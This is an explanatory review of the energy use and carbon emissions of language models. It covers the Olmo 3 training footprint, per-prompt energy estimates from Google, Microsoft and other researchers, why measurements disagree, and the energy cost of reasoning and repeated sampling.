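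Later studies also counted other sources of emissions. The 2022 assessment of BLOOM, an open language model, included hardware manufacturing and the electricity the cluster used while idle. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), which describes that assessment, added emissions from development for a series of models with up to 13 billion parameters. The final runs emitted 312 tonnes, 813 development runs emitted 159 tonnes, and the share of hardware manufacturing emissions attributed to the models was 22 tonnes.

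For Olmo 3, whose largest model has 32 billion parameters, the final runs were a small part of the total.

| Source of Olmo 3's emissions | Tonnes of CO2e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 | 15% |
| Experiments and failed runs | 2,757 | 65% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 675 | 16% |
| Making the hardware | 172 | 4% |
| Total | 4,251 | 100% |

The first two rows are the most reliable because they are based on metered power and recorded GPU-hours. The synthetic data came from Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, but the 675-tonne figure appears to be based on the overhead and carbon intensity of the team's cluster in Texas. The hardware row uses a rough estimate of the emissions from manufacturing a server, because NVIDIA had not published its own figure when the researchers chose theirs.

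Development emitted half as much as the final training runs in the 2025 study, but more than four times as much for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues understate this increase by describing it as a rise from about 50% of all computation to 82%. The 50% was relative to final training alone, and development's share of the combined total was only a third. They attribute the increase to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and more than 91% in every later stage.

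Financial data suggest the same for larger companies. Denain and Wu (2026) studied company disclosures in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Morrison and colleagues cite their estimate that final runs made up 10–23% of this spending at three companies, which Ostrovsky names as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Spending isn't the same as electricity use, but the two methods agree despite being so different. If electricity use is proportional to spending, these companies' research and development emits, in total, four to ten times as much as the final runs.

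Developers also learn things from failed experiments that they will use in the next model, so it is reasonable to assign only part of the 2,757 tonnes to Olmo 3, provided that the next model is assigned a share. Current practice mostly assigns the emissions from failed experiments to no model.

### Inference during training

Some training involves inference, the same work a model does to answer users. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a late stage of training for models that reason at length, the model uses inference to write many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. Other GPUs then adjust the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

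Morrison and colleagues measured the electricity used in training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. Its final reinforcement learning and a smaller stage before it used 98,464 kWh, 87% of which went to generating the model's attempts at problems. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and the GPUs that adjusted the parameters spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for them. The equivalent stages for the version that answers without long reasoning used 5,659 kWh, about a seventeenth as much.

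Inference is still the smaller part of training as a whole. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took 1.42 million kWh, so across all the Olmo 3 models, the attempts the models wrote accounted for only about 5% of the energy of the final runs. The share is larger with development included, because generating synthetic data and writing attempts during experiments are also inference. Assuming 600 watts per GPU for the attempts in experiments, as in the final runs, inference caused roughly a quarter of Olmo 3's 4,251 tonnes of emissions.

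Morrison and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to take a growing share, because models are reasoning for longer and developers increasingly train them to carry out long sequences of actions.

### Spreading training emissions over prompts

To compare training with use, an analyst can divide the training emissions by the number of prompts the model answers before its developer retires it. The totals and prompt counts in this table are invented.

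| Training emissions | 1 billion prompts | 100 billion prompts | 1 trillion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 t | 1 g | 0.01 g | 0.001 g |
| 10,000 t | 10 g | 0.1 g | 0.01 g |
| 100,000 t | 100 g | 1 g | 0.1 g |

Answering the median Gemini prompt causes 0.093 grams of emissions by the location-based method. If training a model emitted 100,000 tonnes, the model would need to answer about a trillion such prompts before its training emissions per prompt fell to that level.

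The total number of prompts a model will answer is unknown until it is retired, so any earlier figure for training emissions per prompt depends on a forecast. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a short chatbot message, for example, includes a share of the energy for developing the model. Analysts also have to divide the emissions from shared training among the models that use it. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Olmo 3 share their pretraining, which accounts for most of the final runs' emissions.

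The training emissions assigned to each prompt are an average, which can mislead someone deciding whether to send a prompt. Sending another prompt to an existing model causes no additional training, and it lowers the training emissions assigned to every other prompt. In the longer run, though, heavy use gives developers the money and the reason to train a successor.

### Whether inference now exceeds training

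Many papers state that inference causes more emissions than training over a model's lifetime. *Quantifying the Energy Consumption and Carbon Emissions of LLM Inference via Simulations* (Özcan, Wiesner and colleagues, 2025) attributes more than half of language models' lifetime emissions to inference, and *SEALing the Gap* (Pathania, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) states that inference quickly surpasses training. Neither team measured the split. Patterson and colleagues repeat an older claim that inference makes up 80–90% of machine-learning work. That claim comes from statements NVIDIA and Amazon made in 2019, around the time they launched inference hardware. The statements described workloads or demand rather than energy, and they predate chatbots with hundreds of millions of users.

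Whether training a model or using it emits more depends on how much people use it and how efficiently the operator runs it. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues simulated short chats on one H100 GPU. OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, would have to serve about 21 billion requests to match the emissions of its final training run if the GPU processed many requests at once, but only about 1 billion if requests arrived one per second and left the GPU underused. Many open models will never get that many requests.

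Stanford HAI's statement that inference can overtake training "within months" is credible for heavily used models, as long as training means only the final run. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 310 GWh, enough to answer 1.3 trillion prompts at the 0.24 watt-hours of the median Gemini prompt. Pathania and colleagues report that some models handle more than 2.5 billion requests a day, and at that rate inference would take 17 months to use as much energy as training. If the average request used ten times as much energy, which is plausible for long reasoning, it would take less than two months. If training also included development, and the total were five times the final run's energy, these estimates would rise to seven years and more than eight months.

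Companies are always training their next models, so the balance between training and inference across a whole company can differ from the balance for any one model. Press reports compiled by Epoch AI suggest that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training. Inference would have cost as much only if it had taken up nearly three-quarters of the remaining $5.6 billion, which also covered staff. Training, including experiments, was therefore probably Anthropic's larger use of computing that year, though spending is only a rough guide to emissions. That may have changed since, because Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, according to Ostrovsky, and most of what it sells is inference.

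## Energy and emissions per prompt

Recent estimates of the energy needed for a short text answer from a large model mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.5 watt-hours. Other published figures for similar answers are ten times higher. Analysts count different equipment, which explains part of the gap, but the number of users sharing each machine usually matters more.

### Prefill, decode and batching

A language model answers a prompt in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

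When there is only one user, decode leaves the chips' arithmetic circuits idle most of the time. To write each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes much longer than the small amount of arithmetic they do with each one. For a model that uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token and stores each in one byte, the chips read about 405 gigabytes per token.

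Operators get around this by batching, or serving many users at once. The chips read each parameter once and use it to compute the next token of every answer in the batch. This splits the energy for reading the parameters, and the energy the server draws just by being switched on, among all those users.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. The gains shrink as the chips near capacity. For Qwen 3 Coder, an open programming model, the gains had nearly stopped at about 512 simultaneous requests, while DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, was still improving at the biggest batch that fitted in memory. Larger batches also make every user wait longer for each token.

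A service with few users can't fill a large batch, even if its operator would accept the delay. For the same reason, running a model on a home computer usually takes more energy per token than in a data centre, as Adolf (2026) points out in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*.

Energy per token also depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), which measured NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips, found that a longer answer can use more energy in total but less per token, because it spreads the fixed energy over more tokens. Lengthening a short prompt adds little energy because prefill has spare capacity, but very long prompts fully occupy the arithmetic circuits, and energy use climbs. A figure for energy per token is therefore valid only for a particular batch size, prompt length and answer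 length.

### Google's measurement

Unlike outside researchers, Elsworth and colleagues could meter the machines that serve Gemini. They recorded the power drawn at the machines' power supplies over at least a day, including the machines running small supporting models that rank and route prompts, and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The table breaks down their figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in May 2025, and does the same for the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres.

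| Energy per median prompt | All data centres | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 0.04 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 0.01 Wh |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | 0.17 Wh |

Many earlier studies counted only the energy used by accelerators, and tested them under a steady, heavy load. Elsworth and colleagues approximated this narrower measure by counting only the accelerators in the most efficient data centres, which gives 0.10 watt-hours per prompt. Their full figure is 0.24 watt-hours. Of the difference, 0.10 watt-hours comes from equipment that the narrower measure leaves out, and 0.04 from including less efficient data centres.

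Google's measured total is about 1.7 times the energy its accelerators use, so researchers who have metered only the accelerators in a busy data centre can multiply by 1.7 to get a rough estimate of the total. Journalists had previously estimated the total by doubling the accelerator figure.

Google's "median" energy per prompt is the average for one model, not the median of individual prompts. For each day, Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt, from lowest to highest. They then added up the models' prompts in that order until they reached half of the day's total, and used the average for the model they had reached as that day's median.

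Suppose, for example, that a small model answers 60% of prompts at an average of 0.2 watt-hours each, a medium one answers 30% at 1 watt-hour, and a large one answers 10% at 5 watt-hours. The small model answers the median prompt, so the published median is 0.2 watt-hours. But the average over all prompts is 0.92 watt-hours, and the large model uses more than half of the electricity. Doubling the large model's energy use would leave the median unchanged.

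Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small and changing group of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, which would make the mean fluctuate. The median is a good choice for describing a typical prompt, but multiplying 0.24 watt-hours by the number of prompts does not give Gemini's total electricity use.

The figure excludes training, data storage, the user's device and the internet connection to the data centre. It also excludes the network inside the data centre, which the researchers estimated to be negligible for text. Google didn't publish the length of a typical answer or the mix of models, so outsiders can't calculate energy per token from the figure. The figure may also be out of date, since the same measure had fallen 33-fold in the preceding year.

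### Microsoft's estimate

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, took a different route. They all work for Microsoft, but they used open models and public data, so anyone can check the calculation. Its core is this equation:

> energy per answer (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (3.6 × tokens per second)

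"Tokens per second" means the server's combined output for everyone it is serving, so this term accounts for batching. Dividing by 3.6 converts kilowatt-seconds to watt-hours. The full equation also includes a term for future efficiency improvements, which the researchers set to 1 in their baseline.

The study ran the equation 10,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, because their exact values were unknown. The standard server held eight H100 chips and could draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, with typical use at about 70% of that. PUE mostly fell between 1.05 and 1.40. Prompts had 500 tokens, and answers had a median of 300. The throughput figures came from published benchmarks of fully loaded servers.

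For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 watt-hours per answer. Half of the simulated answers used between 0.16 and 0.60 watt-hours. The range is wide mainly because answers vary so much in length.

A single round of the calculation, with 70% of maximum power (7.14 kilowatts), a PUE of 1.2 and an illustrative 2,300 tokens per second, gives the same result:

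> 1.2 × 7.14 × 300 ÷ (3.6 × 2,300) = 0.31 Wh

At a tenth of that throughput, 230 tokens per second, the answer takes 3.1 watt-hours. This is close to the estimate of about 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT prompt that the researcher Alex de Vries published in 2023 and that news reports still repeat. Oviedo and colleagues reject that estimate as outdated and based on conditions without batching.

A real server this lightly loaded would draw less than 7.14 kilowatts, so poor batching would raise the energy per answer by a large factor, though somewhat less than ten. Oviedo and colleagues put an idle server's power at 2.7 kilowatts, and even at that level, 230 tokens per second would mean 1.2 watt-hours per answer.

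Throughput is also the least certain input. For Llama 3.1 405B, with the same prompt and answer lengths, one benchmark gives 2,050 tokens per second and another gives 3,662. The three models differ even more from one another. Putting their benchmark speeds into the equation gives 0.14 watt-hours for NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra and 0.67 for DeepSeek-R1, so 0.31 is a midpoint for models that vary widely.

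The main analysis by Oviedo and colleagues counts only output tokens. This works for short questions, but they acknowledge that their method handles long prompts, such as pasted documents, poorly. In one set of benchmarks, Llama 3.1 405B produced 3,662 tokens per second with 500-token prompts, but only 579 with 5,000-token prompts and shorter answers. At the same power, each output token in the second case would take about six times as much energy.

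The figure of 0.31 watt-hours also leaves out idle machines, which Google's 0.24 includes. The researchers account for them only when calculating totals, which they multiply by 1.31 to cover uneven demand over the day, spare servers and networking. They estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours each, more than twice the median. Part of the difference comes from the factor of 1.31, and the rest comes from a minority of long answers that pull the average well above the median.

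### Altman's figure and the estimate from response times

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. He did not say how he got the figure, which energy uses it included or how long the answers were. The figure is an average, whereas the Google and Microsoft results are medians, so their closeness is weaker evidence than it seems. If ChatGPT's energy use is as skewed as Gemini's, its median would be well below 0.34 watt-hours.

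*How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimated the energy use of 30 models from public data on how quickly each service responds and assumptions about the hardware it runs on. The method multiplies the response time by a share of the server's power. A short query to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with 100 input tokens and 300 output tokens, used an estimated 0.42 watt-hours.

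The share of power depends on the batch size, which the researchers couldn't observe, so they assumed it was 8. In their sensitivity test, halving the batch to 4 raised the estimate to about 0.76 watt-hours, while doubling it to 16 lowered it to about 0.24. They defend small batches on the grounds that commercial services begin answering in under a second. But the Michigan measurements show energy per token still falling at batches of several hundred, so a busy provider has a strong incentive to use batches much larger than 16.

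If an operator puts more users on each server, each answer arrives more slowly but takes less energy. Jegham and colleagues' method assumes a fixed batch size, so it would count the slower answer as using more energy. This error may explain why they estimate 1.27 watt-hours for a short query to Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.24 for Llama 3.3 70B, a model of the same size on the same assumed hardware.

The same weakness affects their highest figures. They estimate that a query with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens to DeepSeek-R1 uses 29 watt-hours on DeepSeek's own servers and 7.4 on Microsoft's. The researchers attribute the gap to inefficient hardware and data centres, but they assume the same server power in both places, and the difference in PUE accounts for only about 13%. Nearly all the rest comes from slower responses, which could mean worse equipment or fuller batches. Their estimate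 for GPT-5 reaches 33.8 watt-hours for a long query with extended reasoning.

### Why two meters disagree about the same model

Researchers can measure the energy use of open models directly because they can run them on their own chips. The best-known projects that do this are AI Energy Score, led by the company Hugging Face, and ML.ENERGY, from the University of Michigan. Both base their headline results on GPU energy alone.

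AI Energy Score runs each model on 1,000 queries ten times, then rates it from one to five stars. It uses CodeCarbon, an open-source tool that reads the GPU's power through NVIDIA's monitoring software and tracks the processor and memory. The project fixes the batch size at 1 to treat all models equally. ML.ENERGY uses a similar tool called Zeus but loads the GPUs with many requests, as a commercial service would. The latest version of ML.ENERGY, described in its *Release* (2026), added reasoning tasks and NVIDIA's newer B200 chips.

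Results for Llama 3.1 70B show how much this choice matters. The table's two measured figures come from Oviedo and colleagues' comparison of published results.

| Source | Energy per answer | What it counts | How the server is loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML.ENERGY | 0.04 Wh | GPUs | Many requests at once |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.09 Wh | Whole server and cooling | Fully loaded |
| Jegham and colleagues | 1.27 Wh | Whole server and cooling | Assumed batch of 8 |
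| AI Energy Score | 1.72 Wh | GPUs | One request at a time |

The highest figure is 43 times the lowest, although both were metered and count only GPUs. The projects use different questions, so answer lengths may explain some of the gap. Oviedo and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of batching and of the specialised software operators use to serve models efficiently.

Differences caused by the measurement boundary are much smaller and easier to correct. ML.ENERGY measured 0.21 watt-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. Multiplying by Google's factor of 1.7 gives 0.36, close to the 0.39 that Oviedo and colleagues calculated for the same model with the whole server and cooling included. This is only a rough check because Google's factor comes from its own chips, but it suggests that the two methods agree when they cover the same things.

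AI Energy Score is meant for comparing models under identical conditions, and its results are useful for that. They greatly overstate the energy the same models would use in a busy data centre, and even the rankings might change there, because some models gain more from batching than others. The choice of model matters, as Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that the energy needs of open models differ by a factor of up to 300 on some tasks.

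### Emissions per answer

An answer using 0.31 watt-hours causes 0.11 grams of operational emissions at the 345 grams per kilowatt-hour that Google reports for its grids. The *CLEER Dashboard*, discussed below, assumes on-site gas generation at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour by default, which would give 0.20 grams.

Jegham and colleagues estimate the carbon emissions of a long DeepSeek-R1 query at about 17 grams on DeepSeek's servers and 2.5 grams on Microsoft's. China's dirtier electricity accounts for only a factor of 1.7 in this difference. The rest comes from differences in estimated energy use, which depend on uncertain assumptions about batch size.

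Mistral AI, a French company, published emissions rather than energy use. Its 2025 life-cycle assessment, done with a consultancy and the French environment agency, gives 1.14 grams of CO2e for a 400-token answer, about twelve times the location-based total for a Gemini prompt. Using 3.3 watt-hours of electricity at 345 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour would emit the same amount. Jegham and colleagues calculated 1.09 grams for the same model and answer length, and cite the match as support for their method. But their figure excludes hardware manufacturing, which a life-cycle assessment normally includes, so the match may be partly luck.

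### Objections to the published figures

Critics complain first that companies publish so few figures. Brookings, an American think tank, notes that technology companies are not obliged to disclose their energy use. Earth911, an environmental website, found in 2026 that only OpenAI and Google had published energy per query. Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity and Apple had not, nor had Microsoft for its Copilot assistant. Companies do not seem to have replaced the two 2025 figures with newer ones, and Adolf was still relying on them at the end of October 2026.

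Independent researchers have tried to estimate the energy use of closed models. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, updated in September 2026, draws on more than 2,400 test runs of open models. It matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, and uses their measured energy to estimate a range. The estimates include idle capacity, cooling and hardware manufacturing. The matching is the weak point, because models that perform alike can still differ in size and in how their operators batch requests, and only the companies can confirm those details for closed models.

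ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy* also objects that Google's figure ignores training, covers only text and had no outside verification. Leaving out training is defensible, since Elsworth and colleagues state the omission openly and any share per prompt would depend on a forecast of the model's total use. The other two objections are fair. An image, a video or a long research report can take far more energy than a text answer, and Google publishes no comparable figures for these.

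The strongest objection to a median energy figure is that it conceals heavy use, but it can be defended as a description of what most people do. According to Ostrovsky, more than 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, which use little computation on each question. It is safe to conclude that asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't have a large footprint.

That defence fails when the subject is the total emissions of a company, or of a person who uses AI for work all day. In Oviedo and colleagues' simulation, making a tenth of queries long raises daily energy use from 0.73 to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, though the median query is still short. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, argues that energy per query is becoming a weak measure because one request to an agent can set off a long series of model calls and web searches, and would prefer energy per completed task. That would be more informative,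 but companies would first have to agree on what counts as a task. In the meantime, they could publish averages and totals alongside their medians without taking new measurements.

### Comparison with web search

In 2009, Google stated that one web search used about 0.3 watt-hours. The popular claim that asking ChatGPT uses ten times as much energy as searching Google comes from dividing de Vries's figure of 3 watt-hours by that number. Based on the 2025 estimates of 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours, a chatbot answer uses 0.8 to 1.4 times as much energy as a search did in 2009.

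A search may now use less energy than a typical chatbot answer, because computers have become far more efficient since 2009. Oviedo and colleagues found no newer public figure for a search, and they think the 2009 one probably overstates the energy a search uses today. If a search now took 0.03 watt-hours, a typical chatbot answer would use about ten times as much. ITPro does give 0.03 watt-hours for a search, but this is a decimal-point error, since it gives the same quantity as 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, which is 0.3 watt-hours.

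One chatbot answer may replace several searches, or a person may still have to search to check it. The two services increasingly overlap, because search engines now use language models and chatbots run web searches.

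## Longer reasoning and repeated sampling

Language models often do better on hard questions if they do more computation before answering. This extra computation at inference is called test-time compute. In its two simple forms, a model either writes a long chain of reasoning before its final answer, or answers the same question several times, after which a vote or a checker picks one answer. Both use more energy because the model writes more tokens.

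### Energy and the length of an answer

Each output token requires another pass through the model, so energy rises roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* splits the energy of a request into two parts:

> energy = fixed energy + output tokens × energy per additional token

The fixed part of the energy use includes prefill, the processing of the prompt. When Llama 3.1 8B answered 2,048-token prompts with 512 tokens, generating the output tokens after the first used about 90% of the energy.

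*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested one model with its reasoning mode on and off. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model generated an average of 10,506 tokens with reasoning on, 75% more than the 5,991 it generated with reasoning off. Energy per problem rose by 76%, while energy per token differed by less than 0.4%.

In Oviedo and colleagues' simulation, raising the median answer from 300 tokens to 5,000 raises the median energy per query from 0.31 watt-hours to 3.91. At Google's emissions rate of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the longer answer causes 1.35 grams of emissions. If a tenth of answers are this long, the service's total energy use more than doubles, and the long answers account for about 60% of it.

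These estimates are probably too low for very long answers, because the simulation assumes that throughput stays constant beyond about 4,000 tokens, when in practice it falls. The chips store results for every token written so far and read them back to write the next one, so later tokens take more work. The stored results also take up memory, so the chips can serve fewer users at once. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, had four models write up to 128,000 tokens and found that the last tokens each took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first.

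### What shared prefill and batching save

Sampling several answers to one question does not necessarily increase energy use in proportion to the number of answers. The model can process the prompt once and reuse the stored results for every answer, which saves the most when the prompt is long and the answers are short. If the server has spare capacity, it can also generate the answers together in a batch.

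In *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) measured how batching affects the GPU energy that two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-1.5B, use to answer school-level word problems. Writing eight answers in one batch took only 2.0 times the energy of one answer for Phi-3-mini on an NVIDIA V100, and 1.6 times for Qwen2.5-1.5B on an A100. When the models wrote the eight answers one after another on A100s, they used 4.6 and 4.9 times as much energy as a single batch of eight, for almost the same number of tokens.

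The additional answers took little extra energy because the GPU had been mostly idle. A busy commercial server already fills its batches with other people's requests, so eight answers there would take closer to eight times the energy of one. Kashaniyan and Jannesari caution that their ratios may not apply to such servers.

### The chance that at least one answer is right

If each answer has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* answers is right is:

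> 1 − (1 − p)^N

Researchers call this chance *coverage*. The table shows coverage for *p* = 0.2 and assumes that energy rises in proportion to the number of answers, as it does on a busy server. The last column divides energy by coverage.

| Answers | Coverage | Energy | Energy per question solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 59% | 4 | 6.8 |
| 16 | 97% | 16 | 16.5 |

Going from one answer to four adds 39 percentage points and uses three more units of energy, but going from four to sixteen adds 38 points and uses twelve more.

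Real gains are usually smaller because *p* differs between questions. If a model always solves a fifth of the questions and never solves the rest, its average *p* is also 0.2, but repeated sampling doesn't help.

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models each write three programs for each of 100 competition problems, giving 500 pairs of model and problem. The models solved 419 of these with a single attempt. At least one of the three programs was correct in 457, compared with the roughly 494 expected if each model had the same chance of success on every problem.

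### Choosing the right answer

Coverage is only an upper limit on accuracy, because the system must still select the right answer. In Yang and colleagues' programming test, the selection method determined whether the result was a gain or a loss.

| How the submitted program was chosen | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 419 |
| The model judges its own three programs | 376 |
| The same, but submitting the first program if the judge names none | 437 |
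| The program that passes the most public examples | 453 |
| Perfect choice | 457 |

Having the model judge its own programs worked worse than making a single attempt, mostly because the model often failed to name a program. Running the programs on the examples published with each problem found nearly all the correct ones. It also cut the cost of the model calls by 12–49%, because no model had to read and compare the programs.

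Mathematics problems have no such examples to run. On these problems, self-judging with the same fallback got 186 of 292 answers right and a simple vote got 182, a difference that could be due to chance. The vote cost 12–21% less.

If a checker accepts some wrong answers, it limits accuracy no matter how many answers are sampled. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and the checker accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 20 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 56% of the time. This is true whether the model writes sixteen answers or a thousand, even though coverage at sixteen is 97%.

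Majority voting needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a wrong answer is the most common, drawing more samples makes voting more likely to choose it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that reliable voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples, where Δ is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most common wrong answer. Selection with a perfect checker needs on the order of 1/Δ. For a gap of 0.1, that is roughly 100 samples for voting and 10 with the checker, ignoring constant factors.

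*The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (Jin, Wei and Brooks, 2025) argues that voting among repeated samples can lower accuracy when each sample has less than a 50% chance of being right. This is true only if the wrong answers tend to agree. With five samples that each have a 40% chance of being right, the vote is right 32% of the time if every wrong answer is the same, but at least 66% of the time if the wrong answers are all different.

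On Kashaniyan and Jannesari's word problems, voting among eight answers raised accuracy from 81% to 90% for Phi-3-mini and from 51% to 70% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Two answers gave no improvement over one, because the vote is tied whenever they disagree.

### What reasoning adds to the same model

Many recent models can answer with reasoning switched on or off. Yang and Armour made 44 comparisons of the two modes, each with the same model on the same hardware. They kept the servers fully loaded, metered the GPUs, and gave the models seven tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and similar skills. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the overall score by a median of 4.5 points.

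The gains varied widely between model families. The median gain was 20.6 points for NVIDIA's Nemotron models and 12.0 for the GLM models, but Qwen models lost a median of 0.7 points. All eight comparisons in which reasoning lowered the score involved Qwen models.

Those losses were partly due to the test's limit on answer length. In the four worst cases, the limit cut off between 25% and 62% of the answers. When Yang and Armour retested four models with a higher limit, scores on the 2026 AIME rose by 7 to 25 points, but the models used up to 6.1 times as much energy. In the last doubling of the limit, each extra point took 1 watt-hour per attempt with one model and 239 watt-hours with another.

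Reasoning also tends to improve accuracy less when a model already does well without it. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* compared limits of 64 and 1,024 reasoning tokens, with Qwen3-8B running one request at a time on an H100. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the higher limit raised accuracy from 26% to 69% and used 7.4 times as much energy. On multiple-choice science questions, it raised accuracy from 90% to 94% and used 4.3 times as much.

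The shorter limit gave more correct answers per joule on both tests, but it left three-quarters of the mathematics problems unsolved, so this ratio is a poor reason to prefer it for mathematics. Yang and Armour avoid such ratios because they can favour low-energy models that are usually wrong. They instead compare the energy needed to reach a given score.

Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that a small reasoning model used 14.3 times as much energy as an ordinary model of roughly similar size, but the ratio was only 1.7 for a pair of very large models. The models in each pair came from different developers, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

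### Extra computation or a larger model

A smaller model uses less energy per token than a larger one, but it writes more tokens when it reasons. Suppose the larger model uses ten times as much energy per token and answers a question in 500 tokens. The smaller model then saves energy only if it reaches the same accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

The same reasoning applies to sampling. With a perfect checker, a small model with *p* = 0.2 needs 15 answers to reach 96% coverage, whereas a larger one with *p* = 0.8 needs two. The larger model uses less energy in total if each of its answers takes less than 7.5 times as much energy as one from the small model.

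Jin and colleagues compared the two routes using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on A100 GPUs. They ran the ordinary models, the same models with a vote taken over five answers, and versions trained to reason. The table shows two ways of improving on the smallest ordinary model.

| Change | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Use the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model | +4.8 points, similar energy | +16.8 points, 40% less energy |
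| Use the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model | +34.3 points, similar energy | +17.3 points, 57% more energy |

Reasoning was clearly better for mathematics. On one set of 500 problems, the smallest reasoning model scored 83% using 135 watt-hours, while the largest ordinary model scored 46% using 425. For coding, a larger model gave a similar improvement for less energy, although reasoning did better at higher levels of accuracy. On common-sense questions, the smallest ordinary model beat the reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

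Reasoning models used an average of 10.4 times as much energy as their ordinary counterparts on the coding tests. The largest increase was on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, where the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used 97 times as much. No reasoning model wrote more than about 46 times as many tokens as its counterpart, so each token in the HumanEval case must have taken at least twice as much energy.

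The mathematics result probably overstates the benefit of reasoning itself. The reasoning models had received later training that the ordinary models had not, so the comparison counts any gains from that training as benefits of reasoning.

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, compare reasoning models with one another and reach a less favourable conclusion about small ones. They count the work of reading stored results from memory as well as the arithmetic. Small models store a lot for their size. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes, three times the size of the model itself, while Qwen3-32B, with more than fifty times as many parameters, needs only 8 gigabytes. A small model therefore loses much of its advantage when it reasons at length.

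For the Qwen3 models, Sadhukhan and colleagues recommend increasing model size to about 14 billion parameters before using longer reasoning or more samples. The threshold was about 7 billion for another family, and their estimates come from a model of NVIDIA's B200 chip, not from metered energy. But Jin and colleagues' measurements on hard mathematics problems fit the same pattern. Moving up to the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model raised accuracy from 46% to 72% and used an extra 0.4 watt-hours, while going from 14 to 32 billion used another 0.6 watt-hours for little gain.

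A larger model has its clearest advantage on questions that mostly test knowledge. In *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025) tried to improve a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in eight subject areas, using an NVIDIA L40S GPU. Voting over up to 16 answers used 72–177% more energy and raised accuracy by at most 7 percentage points. Reasoning used more than 120 times as much energy. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters used only 36–65% more energy than the small one and was more accurate in every subject than the small model with either method.

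The factor of 120 is so high because the small model normally answered with a single letter, which is one token, but could write up to 512 tokens when reasoning. The factor would be much lower for questions that already need an answer of several hundred tokens. The researchers also ran only one request at a time. The mathematics scores are suspect because the small model got only 11% right, while guessing among four options would give 25%. Even so, the larger model's advantage is too consistent to dismiss.

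Recent reasoning models are often only slightly better than good ordinary models. In each of the three size groups that Yang and Armour tested, a reasoning model had the highest score, but a model with reasoning switched off came within five points of it while using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy. In one extreme case, a Granite model with reasoning scored lower than a Gemma model without it and used 27 times as much energy.

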